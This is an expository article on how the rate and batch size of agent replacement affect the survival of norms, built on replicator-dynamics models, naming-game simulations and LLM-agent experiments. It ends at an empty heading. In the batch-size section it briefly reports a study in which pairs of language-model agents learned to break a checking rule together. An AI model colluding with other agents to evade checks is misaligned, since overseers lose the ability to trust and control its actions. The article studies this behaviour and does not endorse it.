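# How the rate at which agents are replaced affects the stability of norms in agent populations

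## What does it mean to replace agents, and how is a norm's stability measured?

People, animals and computer programs that learn from one another can settle into shared ways of behaving, or norms. Over time, some members of the population leave and are replaced by newcomers who don't know its norms. Researchers study when a norm survives this turnover, when it breaks down, and how much depends on the rate of replacement. The work comes from evolutionary game theory, experimental psychology and machine learning, but little of it varies that rate directly. Most experiments either use one replacement schedule or compare a single schedule with no replacement.

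In a simple example, ten agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to 100 tons. Together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If they take 60, the remaining 40 grow only to 80. The agents have settled on a monthly limit of five tons each, but every tenth month two of them are replaced by newcomers who have never heard of the limit. It may persist because the newcomers copy what they see or because the others complain when someone takes eight tons, but it may fail if the newcomers overfish before they learn it and the others follow them. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built a simulation called GovSim around such a lake, with five agents instead of ten.

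### Norms, conventions and the games beneath them

A norm is a pattern of behaviour that members of a population follow and expect others to follow. The expectation matters as much as the behaviour. If ten agents each take five tons because their boats hold no more, they share a habit but not a norm. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, divide the expectation into an empirical part, about what others typically do, and a normative part, about what one ought to do. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) instead emphasises sanctions, and counts behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of approval or disapproval supports it. It also conjectures that populations tend to keep their established norms and that new arrivals adopt them, but neither conjecture limits how fast new agents may arrive.

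The five-ton limit is a cooperative norm, meaning that individuals give something up by following it and the group benefits. It addresses a social dilemma, in which each member gains by holding back although all do better if all contribute. The standard laboratory version is the public goods game. In the version Muralidharan and colleagues used, four players each receive 10 tokens and choose how many to put into a common fund, which is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among them. Each token contributed returns only 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it. Players end with 16 tokens each if everyone gives everything and 10 if nobody gives, but a lone free-rider among three full contributors ends with 22.

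A convention, such as driving on the left, is a coordinating norm under which each agent does best by doing what most others do. The philosopher David Lewis described conventions in 1969 as regularities that solve a coordination problem within a group, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) still treats his account as the received view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives eating and sleeping as examples of regularities that everyone follows but that are not conventions.

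*Replicator dynamics with turnover of players* (Juul, Kianercy and colleagues, 2013) gives a numerical example of a coordination game. Two players each choose A or B. Each gets 6 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they choose differently, the player who chose A gets nothing and the other gets 3. Both matched outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone. If a share *x* of possible partners choose A, then A earns 6*x* on average and B earns 3*x* + 2(1 − *x*). The two are equal at *x* = 0.4, which is the tipping point above which A earns more and below which B does.

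If a norm limits how much agents fish from a lake, a clever newcomer could work out a sustainable catch from the lake's growth rule but would still be tempted to exceed it. A newcomer can't work out by reasoning which of two equally good signals the incumbents use, but once it has learned the signal, it has no reason to depart from it.

### Replacement rate, lifespan and learning time

An agent that enters without the experience of the agent it replaces is a fresh learner, or newcomer. The agents already present when it arrives are incumbents. The replacement fraction, *f*, is the share of the population replaced at one event, and the replacement interval, *T*, is the time between events. The replacement rate is *f* divided by *T*. At the lake, *f* is 0.2 and *T* is ten months, so the rate is 0.02 per month. If the agents that leave are chosen at random, an agent's expected lifespan is the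 inverse of the rate, here 50 months.

When agents are removed at random, their stays vary widely around that average. A fifth of any group of arrivals leaves at the next replacement event, and only about a third stay beyond month 50. If the oldest agents always leave first, every newcomer stays exactly 50 months. Juul and colleagues, whose model does vary the replacement rate, show that continuous random replacement produces an exponential distribution of experience, with many novices and few veterans.

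The effect of lifespan depends on how long a newcomer takes to learn the norm. If learning takes ten months and lifespans are exponentially distributed, about 18 per cent of the population is still learning at any moment when the mean lifespan is 50 months, and 63 per cent when it is ten months. In the second case, most agents behave much as untaught agents do, so the population's behaviour moves towards the newcomer prior, the probability that a newcomer follows the norm before it has learned anything from the population. In the model of Juul and colleagues, the prior alone determines behaviour in the limit of infinitely fast turnover.

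Learning times differ widely between settings. *Human cooperation in changing groups in a large-scale public goods game* (Otten, Frey and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 1.5 million decisions in the online game Ikariam, where the players on an island jointly fund a sawmill. Players gave about 14 per cent of their available resources as newcomers to an island and 32 per cent as incumbents. Their contributions rose for about 20 weeks before levelling off at 40 per cent. If an island lost half its players every month, few of its members would have stayed long enough to reach that level. Turnover varied between islands, but no experimenter assigned it, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of whatever made players come and go.

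In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, Li and Bowling (2019) trained neural networks to describe objects to one another. A new speaker and listener needed around 6,000 training iterations to communicate reliably. The researchers also set each listener's lifespan at 6,000 iterations, so a listener was replaced soon after it became competent.

The unit of time used to measure replacement also needs some care. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, kept five agents of each of two types and replaced one of each type every 25,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Only one pair trained in each epoch, so each agent trained for about 5,000 epochs between replacements. When the population was a single pair, they shortened the interval to 5,000 epochs to keep the amount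 of training per agent the same.

### What the word "replacement" leaves open

Populations with the same replacement rate can replace agents on different schedules. Li and Bowling reset a population of ten listeners at the same rate in two ways, either one at a time, every 600 iterations, or all together, every 6,000. Under the first schedule, staggered replacement, listeners of many ages are always present. Under the second, batch replacement, no experienced listener remains after a reset, and only the speaker, which was never replaced, preserves the language. The size of the batch that a norm can survive depends partly on which agents remain to teach it.

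Replacement also requires a rule for choosing which agents to remove. Cogswell and colleagues kept the interval between replacements fixed and tried random removal, oldest-first removal and a mostly worst-first rule, under which the least accurate agent left with a probability of at least 80 per cent. Under all three rules, the agents' language extended better to unfamiliar combinations of features than it did without replacement, and no rule was consistently better than the others. The experiment tested a language's structure, so it leaves open whether the rule affects a norm's survival. It probably does, because oldest-first removal takes away the agents with the longest experience of the norm, while worst-first removal can take newcomers before they have had time to learn. If newcomers also derive from successful agents, worst-first removal becomes selective replacement, which is a rather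 different process.

The least visible of these choices is what a newcomer inherits. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that are rewarded. If the agent is a neural network, what it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Resetting the weights to random values erases that learning, whereas copying them from an incumbent gives the newcomer what the incumbent has learned.

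Language-model agents differ because the underlying network has already learned from a huge body of text, and its weights usually stay fixed while the population interacts. An agent's knowledge of its companions is in its context, the text that the model receives before each decision. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), each agent had a record of its last five interactions, which was empty at the start. Clearing that record would turn an incumbent into a newcomer, but the newcomer would still have the model's existing preferences. When agents without any history could choose any letter of the alphabet as a name, they overwhelmingly chose A. A convention of saying "A" could therefore survive any amount of turnover, even if no newcomer learned it from incumbents.

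An operator can also give the newcomer a prompt that states the rule, or pass on advice from its predecessor. In an experiment in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents stored lessons from each episode in a lasting memory bank. Replacing an agent but keeping the memory bank would preserve much of what replacement is supposed to remove.

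Newcomers sometimes differ from incumbents in more than experience. Piatti and colleagues tested the robustness of cooperation in their lake simulation by adding a fifth agent after the first four had been given three months to reach a sustainable arrangement. The newcomer had not seen that history, and its prompt also told it to maximise its own profit and disregard the welfare of the others. The experiment therefore does not show whether any harm it did came from ignorance or from greed.

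*Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* (Caldwell, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019) reviews the two main designs experimental psychologists use to study turnover. In a linear transmission chain, participants attempt a task one at a time, each after seeing the previous participant's result. Information flows only forward and the generations never work side by side, which amounts to batch replacement with *f* = 1 and a record left behind. In an overlapping replacement design, newcomers join a group that still has experienced members, and each side can influence the other. *Cultural Evolution and Perpetuation of Arbitrary Communicative Conventions in Experimental Microsocieties* describes groups of four in which one person drew and three guessed the meaning. After each round the most experienced member left and a novice joined, so no founder remained by the fifth round.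 Caldwell and colleagues contrast both designs with closed groups, whose membership never changes. Success in a closed group may only reflect what its members learned for themselves, so it is weak evidence of what a newcomer would pick up.

McCarter and Sheremeta (2013), in *You Can't Put Old Wine in New Bottles*, replaced two members of four-person groups at once, midway through a coordination game. Trust and performance fell. Information about the newcomers' past performance reduced the harm, but only if the newcomers also knew the old members' record. The study used one replacement event of one size, and the drawing experiment also used a single replacement schedule.

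### Measuring stability

The simplest measure is the compliance level, the share of agents or actions that fit the norm. GovSim records the opposite, the percentage of harvesting decisions that exceed the sustainable threshold. A group average can mislead when agents are being replaced. If newcomers give 14 per cent and incumbents 32, as in Ikariam, replacing a quarter of the incumbents with newcomers lowers the average from 32 to 27.5 per cent, even though no remaining incumbent has changed. Newcomers and incumbents need separate figures because a drop caused by newcomers reverses as they learn, while a drop among incumbents may not.

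Survival time is how long the norm, or the resource it protects, lasts. Piatti and colleagues counted the months in which the stock stayed above five tons, up to a maximum of twelve, and defined the survival rate as the share of runs that reached the maximum. With GPT-4o, the strongest of the models they tested in 2024, the profit-seeking newcomer cut mean survival from 9.3 to 6.6 months and the survival rate from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. This is thin evidence, because there were only five runs in each of three scenarios and the survival rate fell from eight runs out of fifteen to five. Their index of equality between agents also fell, from 94.4 to 71.7, so a resource can last longer than the norm of sharing it fairly. The twelve-month cap also makes it impossible to distinguish a norm that would fail in month 13 from one that would last indefinitely. A test of stability under turnover has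 to run for several agent lifespans, or many of the founders will still be there at the end.

A replacement event can also be treated as a shock, with stability measured by how far the norm declines and how quickly it recovers. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues developed such a measure for groups of people and groups of language-model agents harvesting apples, although their shocks removed apples rather than agents. For each indicator, such as the number of apples left, they compared the disturbed run with an undisturbed baseline, first from the start of the shock to the worst point and then from there to the end of the recovery. The score equals 1 when the disturbance has no effect. Without a baseline, a researcher comparing contributions in Ikariam before and after replacement would blame replacement for a decline already under way, since contributions fell over time even in groups without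 newcomers.

When replacement repeats, the population also has to recover before the next round. A population that needs eight months to recover and loses members every ten months returns to its previous level each time. If it loses members every five months instead, each new loss comes before it has recovered from the last one.

Muralidharan and colleagues replaced four of their twelve language-model agents, once, with agents whose normative expectation was half the prevailing one. They varied the timing of this shock but not its size. Five rounds after a shock at round 20, the gap between the replacements and the other agents had almost closed, but some of it remained five rounds after a shock at round 10. The older norm seems to have been more resilient. Contributions and normative expectations recovered at different speeds, so measuring compliance alone would have missed part of the disturbance.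 Asking agents about their expectations also affected their behaviour, however. They saw their own answers in later rounds, and this raised contributions by roughly 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of ten.

In a study of human groups, *Cooperation between newcomers and incumbents*, Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2021) found that disagreement over how much members should contribute weakened the shared norm. Contributions did not fall, because punishment led low-contributing newcomers to give more. A review by Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2024), *Social norm dynamics and cooperation in changing groups*, concludes that newcomers adjust how much they cooperate without necessarily adopting the group's norms. Such compliance could well end when the punishers leave.

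Complete compliance before and after a turnover does not show that the same norm persisted. Ashery and colleagues started with populations that agreed on one name and introduced agents who always used another. Once there were enough of these committed agents, everyone switched to their name. Coordination was complete before and after the switch, but the convention had changed, even without turnover. Detecting such a change requires comparing the content of the norms. Cogswell and colleagues did this for languages by measuring how far two agents' choices of word for the same object diverge. Applied to newcomers and stored copies of the founders, such a measure would distinguish a norm that persisted from one that drifted or was replaced.

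A norm can be stable by all of these measures and still be a bad one. In the coordination game of Juul and colleagues, a population in which everyone plays B earns 2 per meeting when it could earn 6. The norm persists because an agent that switches alone earns nothing. Turnover fast enough to upset this norm might benefit the population.

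## What does a simple game model predict as replacement speeds up?

Juul and colleagues derived an equation for calculating how fast turnover must be to upset a norm, good or bad. They added turnover to the replicator equation, a standard model in evolutionary game theory in which strategies spread when they earn more than the average.

Suppose the members of a large population choose between A and B, and a share *x* of them plays A. Someone playing B learns of A at a rate equal to *x*, because common strategies are easier to come across. If A has the higher payoff, that player switches with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Since a share 1 − *x* plays B, the flow from B to A is *x*(1 − *x*)(payoff of A − payoff of B). When B has the higher payoff, the flow is negative and players move from A to B. The average payoff weights each strategy's payoff by its share, so the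 flow equals *x*(payoff of A − average payoff), which is the replicator equation.

Now let a share *p* of the players leave in each unit of time. They take *px* A players with them, and the newcomers who fill their places include *px*₀, where *x*₀ is the newcomer prior. Only the players who stay continue to learn, so the learning term shrinks by a factor of 1 − *p*:

d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *p*) *x*(payoff of A − average payoff) + *p*(*x*₀ − *x*)

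Dividing by 1 − *p* changes only the unit of time and gives the final form:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(payoff of A − average payoff) + *χ*(*x*₀ − *x*), where *χ* = *p*/(1 − *p*)

The learning term moves the population towards whichever strategy currently has the higher payoff. The turnover term pulls the population towards the newcomer prior, and the pull is stronger the further the population is from that prior. *χ* is 0.11 if a tenth of the players leave per unit of time, and 1 if half leave.

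Whether a given *χ* is high or low depends on the size of the payoffs. If all payoffs double, players switch twice as fast and the population can withstand twice the *χ*. Juul and colleagues point out that changing *χ* is equivalent to multiplying all payoffs by a constant and rescaling time. The effect of turnover in the model therefore depends on its speed relative to learning, so a replacement rate in agents per month means little unless we also know how much an agent learns in a month.

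### How a good norm collapses

The paper applies the equation to two interacting populations. A single population is easier to follow, so the calculations here and in the next two subsections are a worked example, not a result of the paper. They use the paper's coordination game, described earlier, in which matching on A pays 6, matching on B pays 2 and the tipping point is *x* = 0.4. Playing A earns 5*x* − 2 more than playing B, so the equation becomes:

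d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(5*x* − 2) + *χ*(*x*₀ − *x*)

Without turnover, a population that starts above 0.4 ends with everyone playing A, and one that starts below 0.4 ends with everyone playing B. In both cases, the population then stays there.

Suppose that A is the established norm and that no newcomer follows it on arrival, so *x*₀ = 0. The right-hand side is then *x*[(1 − *x*)(5*x* − 2) − *χ*]. It equals zero if *x* = 0, or if

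(1 − *x*)(5*x* − 2) = *χ*, which gives *x* = [7 ± √(9 − 20*χ*)]/10

The larger solution is the share of followers at which the norm settles, and the smaller is the share below which it can't recover. At *χ* = 0.25 these are 0.9 and 0.5, and at *χ* = 0.4 they are 0.8 and 0.6. A still has the higher payoff whenever more than 40 per cent of agents play it, but at *χ* = 0.25 a population with 45 per cent playing A loses the norm because departures remove A players faster than the remaining B players switch to A.

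The two solutions meet at *x* = 0.7 when *χ* reaches 0.45. At that point B players make up 30 per cent of the population, and learning converts 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 0.315 of the population to A per unit of time. Turnover removes A players at the same rate, 0.45 × 0.7 = 0.315. With any more turnover, losses exceed gains at every level of compliance, and the share playing A falls from 0.7 to 0.

The behaviour of long-standing members would give little warning of this. Every agent arrives playing B and, at the brink, switches to A at a rate of 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 per unit of time. About 90 per cent of the agents who have stayed for an average lifespan therefore play A, and the only agents who don't comply are those who have not yet learned to. Juul and colleagues found a similar difference by experience in rock-paper-scissors, where 80 per cent of newcomers played rock and the most experienced players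 played only paper.

The collapse can also be slow. Suppose compliance has settled at 0.9 with *χ* = 0.25. If *χ* then rises to 0.46, just past the critical value, compliance takes about eight average lifespans to fall to 0.5. If *χ* rises to 0.9, the same fall takes about one. An experimenter who stopped after three or four lifespans could easily record the population at *χ* = 0.46 as stable.

Lowering turnover afterwards does not bring the norm back. Once nobody plays A, agents have no A players to imitate, and newcomers don't arrive playing A. Even if a few A players remained, they would earn less than the others and switch. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. To restore the norm at *χ* = 0.25, more than half the population would have to start playing A for some reason other than lower turnover.

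### How a population escapes a bad norm

Now suppose that everyone plays B and earns 2, and that newcomers choose at random, so *x*₀ = 0.5. Setting d*x*/d*t* to zero and solving for *χ* gives the turnover that holds the population at a given low share of A players:

*χ* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2 − 5*x*)/(0.5 − *x*)

This expression rises from zero at *x* = 0 to a maximum of 0.5625 at *x* = 0.25, then falls back to zero at *x* = 0.4. Slower turnover leaves most of the population following the bad norm. At *χ* = 0.34, for instance, about 10 per cent play A, and nearly all of them are recent arrivals who will soon give it up.

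At *χ* = 0.5625 the right-hand side of the equation factorises into

d*x*/d*t* = −5(*x* − 0.25)²(*x* − 0.9)

so the only other equilibrium is 0.9. Slightly faster turnover removes the resting point at 0.25, and the share of A players climbs to about 0.9. The average payoff rises from 2.1 to 5.2. If turnover then stops, the remaining B players switch to A, and everyone earns 6. If it keeps rising instead, the population fills with newcomers who choose at random, and the average payoff sinks towards 2.75. A temporary burst of turnover therefore does more good than a permanent increase.

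The same mathematics appears in models without turnover. *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* (Ruijgrok and Ruijgrok, 2005) studies a coordination game in which players spontaneously switch strategy at a fixed rate. Matching on the better option pays 2, and matching on the worse one pays 1. Above a switching rate of about 0.11, only the equilibrium near the better option remains. Switching at that rate has the same effect as replacing players at twice the rate with newcomers who toss a coin, so *χ* is about 0.22. An observer who sees only the shares of A and B players over time therefore can't tell whether a population is replacing its members or keeping members who experiment. In both models, escape from the worse option happens at a definite switching or replacement rate, unlike the occasional switches between conventions that *The Evolution of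 Conventions* (Young, 1991) traces to chance mistakes in a finite population.

*Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) proves a comparable result about exploration for agents that learn by reinforcement. The agents choose between a wasteful technology and a better one, each of which becomes more profitable as more agents use it. A parameter called temperature sets how often they try options that look inferior. In one example, the share invested in the wasteful technology falls to 69 per cent as the temperature rises to its critical value, then drops to 15 per cent just beyond it. When the temperature returns to zero, everyone ends up with the better technology. A uniform tax on payoffs would have the same effect as a higher temperature, because agents with less at stake explore more. By the scaling argument above, such a tax would also make a given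 amount of turnover more disruptive.

### Where newcomers start

At the tipping point A and B have equal payoffs, so learning stops and only turnover changes the share playing A. In the example, d*x*/d*t* at *x* = 0.4 is *χ*(*x*₀ − 0.4). Turnover can therefore push the population across the tipping point only downward, away from norm A, if fewer than 40 per cent of newcomers play A, and only upward, away from norm B, if more than 40 per cent do. Whether the norm at risk fails depends on the replacement rate.

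The rate required also depends on the prior. These values come from the same equation:

| Newcomer prior | Norm that fails | Critical *χ* | Share playing A before and after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.45 | 0.70 to 0 |
| 0.2 | A | 0.64 | 0.67 to 0.06 |
| 0.3 | A | 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.12 |
| 0.5 | B | 0.56 | 0.25 to 0.90 |
| 0.8 | B | 0.27 | 0.21 to 0.98 |
| 1 | B | 0.20 | 0.20 to 1 |

A population whose newcomers follow the good norm 30 per cent of the time can withstand almost twice the turnover of one whose newcomers never follow it. An operator can therefore protect a norm by raising newcomers' initial compliance instead of slowing replacement, and in this game 40 per cent is enough that turnover no longer threatens the norm. But if the established norm is the bad one, newcomers who mostly follow it will never displace it, however fast they arrive.

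### Two populations with different turnover

In Juul and colleagues' own example, members of one population play the coordination game against members of another. In the first population, 90 per cent of newcomers start with A, compared with 10 per cent in the second. Both populations begin with these same proportions playing A. The researchers held *χ* at 2 in the second population and varied it in the first.

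When turnover in the first population is low, its members have time to adapt to partners who mostly play B, and B comes to dominate. Just below *χ* = 0.71, the paper's equations predict that about 39 per cent of the first population and 10 per cent of the second play A. Just above it, the shares settle at 90 and 40 per cent, and both populations earn far more. Faster turnover helps because it keeps adding newcomers who favour A to the first population, which gives members of the second a reason to learn A.

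The equilibrium dominated by B still exists at *χ* = 0.71, but the starting point now lies in the range from which the populations reach the better outcome. Populations already settled on B remain there until *χ* reaches about 0.91, where that equilibrium disappears. Between these two values, turnover prevents new populations from adopting the bad norm but is too slow to remove it from old ones. An experiment that starts every run with fresh agents would detect only the lower threshold.

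Juul and colleagues found that, away from these jumps, low turnover in either population generally raises payoffs in both, because more players have enough experience to choose well.

### A test on auction data

Juul and colleagues also compared the equation with bids from a website that ran lowest unique bid auctions. Each player pays a fee and bids a whole number, and the item goes to the lowest bid that nobody else has made. Pigolotti, Bernhardsson and colleagues had already analysed 724 of these auctions, with between 26 and 4,748 bids each, in *Equilibrium strategy and population-size effects in lowest unique bid auctions* (2011). In auctions with fewer than about 200 bids, the distribution of bids closely matched the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In those with more than 2,000, the frequency of bids declined exponentially as the bids got higher,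 as one would expect from people who know little about the game except that high bids cost more.

Turnover could explain the difference. In simulations by Pigolotti and colleagues, players adapted more slowly as the auction grew. At the same replacement rate, players in a small auction would then have time to learn before they left, while those in a large one would still bid much as they did on arrival. Juul and colleagues took the exponential pattern as the newcomer prior and fitted a single value of *χ*, 0.0062, to 60 auctions of different sizes. The model's total squared distance from the data was 89,084, compared with 253,526 for the Nash equilibrium. The turnover model therefore fits much better, but its error is still about three times the 30,335 or so expected from chance variation alone.

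I would be a mistake to read this as a measurement of turnover.

The researchers fitted *χ* instead of counting arrivals and departures, and they took the newcomer prior from the same large auctions they then used the model to explain. Nobody set or varied the replacement rate in any auction. Over 14 auctions of about 1,400 bids each, the distance from the Nash equilibrium showed no trend, which is consistent with a steady inflow of novices, but the estimate was too imprecise to exclude slow learning. Imitation may also explain the bids. *Learning by similarity-weighted imitation in winner-takes-all games* (Mohlin, Östling and Wang, 2020) found that a model in which players imitate bids similar to the winning one explains field and laboratory data from a closely related game. Bidders in these auctions also try to differ from one another, so even a perfect fit would not test the predicted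 collapse and escape of norms.

### Where the model stops applying

The equation describes an infinitely large population, in which chance plays no part. According to the textbook chapter *Mean Dynamics*, such equations approximate a population of individual agents well if there are many agents, few revise their behaviour at once, and the time span is limited. In the worked example at *χ* = 0.4, the share of agents following the norm settles at 0.8 and can't recover from below 0.6. That gap is 200 agents in a population of 1,000 but only two in a population of ten, where an unlucky run of departures could end the norm well before *χ* reaches 0.45. The thresholds are therefore probably too optimistic for groups of four to twelve, the size used in many experiments. The equation also leaves out batch replacement, because it spreads departures evenly over time.

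The model's predictions depend on how players imitate strategies with higher payoffs. Under another rule in *Mean Dynamics*, an agent copies anyone whose strategy has a higher payoff, however small the difference. Combined with turnover and *x*₀ = 0, that rule makes compliance equal to 1 − *χ*. Compliance therefore falls steadily as *χ* rises and collapses only at *χ* = 0.6, when it reaches the tipping point of 0.4. Doubling the payoffs would not change this result. Modelling agents who adopt a behaviour through exposure alone, regardless of its payoff, requires a different equation.

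Many cooperative norms have no tipping point unless agents have an incentive to comply. In the public goods game described earlier, keeping a token earns more than contributing it, however many others contribute. Without punishment or a similar incentive, the equation has a single equilibrium, between no cooperation and the newcomer prior. Faster turnover then raises cooperation, because agents have less time to learn that free-riding earns more before they are replaced.

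The fixed newcomer prior is perhaps the most restrictive assumption. It suits agents that must act before they have seen the population, such as copies of a language model with an empty record, but not newcomers who observe others first. In *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2023), each newcomer observes a few incumbents and plays the best response to what it saw for life. With the payoffs used above, a newcomer who observes three incumbents plays A if at least two of them do. If 70 per cent of incumbents play A, 78 per cent of newcomers will, so each round of replacement strengthens the norm. Only newcomers learn in this model. The paper fixes the replacement rate at 1, but a higher rate would bring the population to the same equilibrium sooner.

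## How fast, and in what batches, can agents be replaced before a norm is lost?

Newcomers often pick up a norm just by meeting agents who follow it, without comparing its payoff with those of alternatives. For example, a new team member hears what the others call a piece of equipment and then uses the same name. Such a norm survives turnover if newcomers learn it fast enough to replace the agents who know it and leave. A model with one rate for learning and one for leaving shows how fast turnover can be before the norm is lost, and researchers have looked for this limit in a few simulations by varying the replacement rate.

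### Learning by contact

Call an agent that knows and follows the norm a carrier, and let *k* be the share of carriers in a large population. An agent that doesn't know the norm learns it at a rate of *βk*, because it meets carriers more often when there are more of them. A share 1 − *k* of the agents still have to learn, so learning adds *βk*(1 − *k*) carriers per unit of time. Agents leave at random at the replacement rate *μ*, and nobody who arrives knows the norm. Departures therefore remove *μk* carriers per unit of time, which gives

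d*k*/d*t* = *βk*(1 − *k*) − *μk*

The share of carriers stops changing at *k* = 1 − *μ*/*β*. With *β* = 0.2, 90 per cent of agents carry the norm if *μ* is 0.02, half do if it is 0.1, and a tenth do if it is 0.18. At *μ* = 0.2 the norm disappears. Epidemiologists use the same equation, with a similar threshold, for infections that people can catch repeatedly. While the norm is rare, a carrier teaches *β* agents per step and stays for 1/*μ* steps on average. The norm persists only if the average carrier teaches more than one agent before it leaves.

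Compliance falls steadily in this model as turnover rises, whereas in the coordination game it dropped from 70 per cent to nothing at a critical rate. This is because carriers here keep following the norm even when hardly anyone else does. An operator who watches compliance would therefore notice the decline before the norm was lost, and could reverse it by slowing replacement while some carriers remained. Recovery is slower when turnover is near the limit. A rare norm doubles its following in about seven steps at *μ* = 0.1 but needs about 35 at *μ* = 0.18.

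As in the coordination game, chance departures can end the norm in a small group even when turnover is below the equation's threshold. But the threshold disappears if even a few newcomers arrive with the norm. If one in a hundred does, a tenth of the population still carries it at *μ* = *β*.

### The size of a batch

Now suppose that an operator replaces a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the population every *T* steps and nobody in between. While carriers are rare, their number grows by a factor of e^(*βT*) between events, and each event leaves 1 − *f* of them. A rare norm therefore regrows only if

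(1 − *f*)e^(*βT*) > 1

Each carrier teaches the most agents when the norm is rare, because nearly everyone it meets still has to learn it. A norm that fails this test will therefore die out even if everyone follows it at the start.

The schedules below all replace a tenth of the population per step on average. The last column gives the share of carriers just before and just after each event, once the cycle has settled, for *β* = 0.2.

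| Share replaced | Steps between events | *β* must exceed | Carriers before and after an event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.105 | 50% and 45% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.139 | 42% and 21% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.256 | The norm dies out |
| 100% | 10 | No value is enough | The norm ends at the first event |

In the 90 per cent schedule, a population that begins with full compliance falls to 10 per cent carriers after the first event and recovers to 40 per cent by the second. It recovers to 20, 11 and 6 per cent before the third, fourth and fifth events. In a population of 100, fewer than one carrier would remain, on average, after the fifth event.

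For the same total number of replacements, large batches damage a norm more because they remove more of the agents who know it. Replacing 90 per cent of the population at once leaves 10 per cent of the norm's original carriers, while replacing a random 10 per cent nine times leaves 39 per cent, because some of the agents removed are recent arrivals.

If a batch of agents is replaced every *T* steps, the largest batch that a norm can survive is just under 1 − e^(−*βT*) of the population. With *β* = 0.2, that is 18 per cent every step, 63 per cent every five steps or 98 per cent every 20. If the operator replaces everyone at once, the norm is lost however long the interval, unless it also exists outside the agents, for instance in a written record. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that had learned to break a checking rule together. In two of three models,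 the habit returned sooner if one experienced agent stayed than if both were replaced.

Batches are even more dangerous to a norm that is worth following only when enough others follow it. The tipping point in the coordination game is 40 per cent compliance, so replacing more than 60 per cent of a fully compliant population at once with agents who don't follow the norm ends it, however long the operator then waits. By contrast, a norm that spreads by contact at *β* = 0.2 can recover from repeated replacements of 90 per cent of the population if they are at least 12 steps apart.

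Which agents leave also matters. Suppose agents leave one after another, oldest first, at the same average rate of a tenth per step, so that each stays exactly ten steps. While the norm is rare, agents of all ages learn it, so on average they have only five steps left to teach it. Under random removal they have an average of ten, because an agent's age doesn't affect when it will leave. Learning must therefore be twice as fast under oldest-first removal for a rare norm to spread, with *β* above 0.2 instead of 0.1. Retiring agents strictly by age may be riskier than the replacement rate suggests.

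These calculations come from a very simple model, which treats agents that lack the norm as having no norm at all. In practice, they may follow a rival norm and teach it to others. The simulations described below replace one agent at a time, so they test the effect of the replacement rate but not of the batch size.

### Populations that share a vocabulary

In a naming game, agents develop a shared vocabulary by talking repeatedly in pairs. The speaker chooses an object and says the word for it that has the highest score in its memory. If the hearer identifies the object, both agents raise that word's score and lower the scores of competing words. A hearer that doesn't know the word can adopt it, and a speaker that has no word for an object can invent one. Popular words succeed more often and so become more popular, until one word dominates for each object.

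Steels (1998), in *The Origins of Ontologies and Communication Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the replacement rate within a run of this game. A closed population first settled on a vocabulary. Then a new learner replaced one agent every 100 games, and the vocabulary stayed the same while communication remained successful. The vocabulary disintegrated when the rate rose to one agent every ten games.

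The number of games each agent played before leaving explains why. Other runs in the paper had 20 agents and 20 objects. If this one did too, the average agent would have played 200 games at the slower rate, or ten per object, but only 20 at the faster rate, or one per object. At the faster rate, it would have left without ever hearing some of the words. Steels tested two rates a factor of ten apart, so the limit lies between them, and the published graph does not show how much the limit varies from run to run.

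The vocabulary was lost partly because newcomers invented their own words, which couldn't spread through the population before their inventors left. The carrier model leaves out this competition between old and new words, so it probably overestimates how stable conventions are when newcomers can easily replace them.

Slow turnover can leave a vocabulary unchanged. In *Spontaneous Lexicon Change*, Steels and Kaplan replaced one of 20 agents every 200 games, so each agent played about 40 games for each of ten objects before being replaced. Success in the games dipped when a new agent arrived, then quickly recovered. The vocabulary was the same after the whole population had been replaced five times.

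In another run, Steels and Kaplan replaced an agent every 100 games, again without any effect on the vocabulary. They then added errors, giving each letter of a spoken word a 5 per cent chance of changing. After a while the vocabulary began to change rapidly, although the agents still understood one another well. The dominant word for one object went from "bagi" to "pagi", then to "kagi", "kugi" and finally "kugo". Steels and Kaplan concluded that errors create variants and turnover helps them become dominant, because a newcomer may learn a variant first and pass it on. They did not compare replacement rates with errors present, so how much turnover such a change requires remains unknown.

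*Language Change in Multi-generational Community*, a reply to this work, disagrees that errors are needed and argues from its own simulations that turnover alone can change a language. The two positions may be compatible. In the faster phase of the 1998 experiment, newcomers who lacked words invented them, so turnover changed the vocabulary without any errors in transmission. At slower rates, newcomers heard the existing words before inventing their own.

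A vocabulary also lasts longer when newcomers can ask about words they don't understand. *Lexicon Convergence in a Population* compared agents that learned words only by working out their meaning for themselves with agents that could also communicate about the words, as people do when they ask what someone meant. Both kinds of population converged on a shared vocabulary about equally well within a single generation, but over several generations the vocabulary broke down faster among agents that could not ask.

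### Newcomers who arrive with a rival norm

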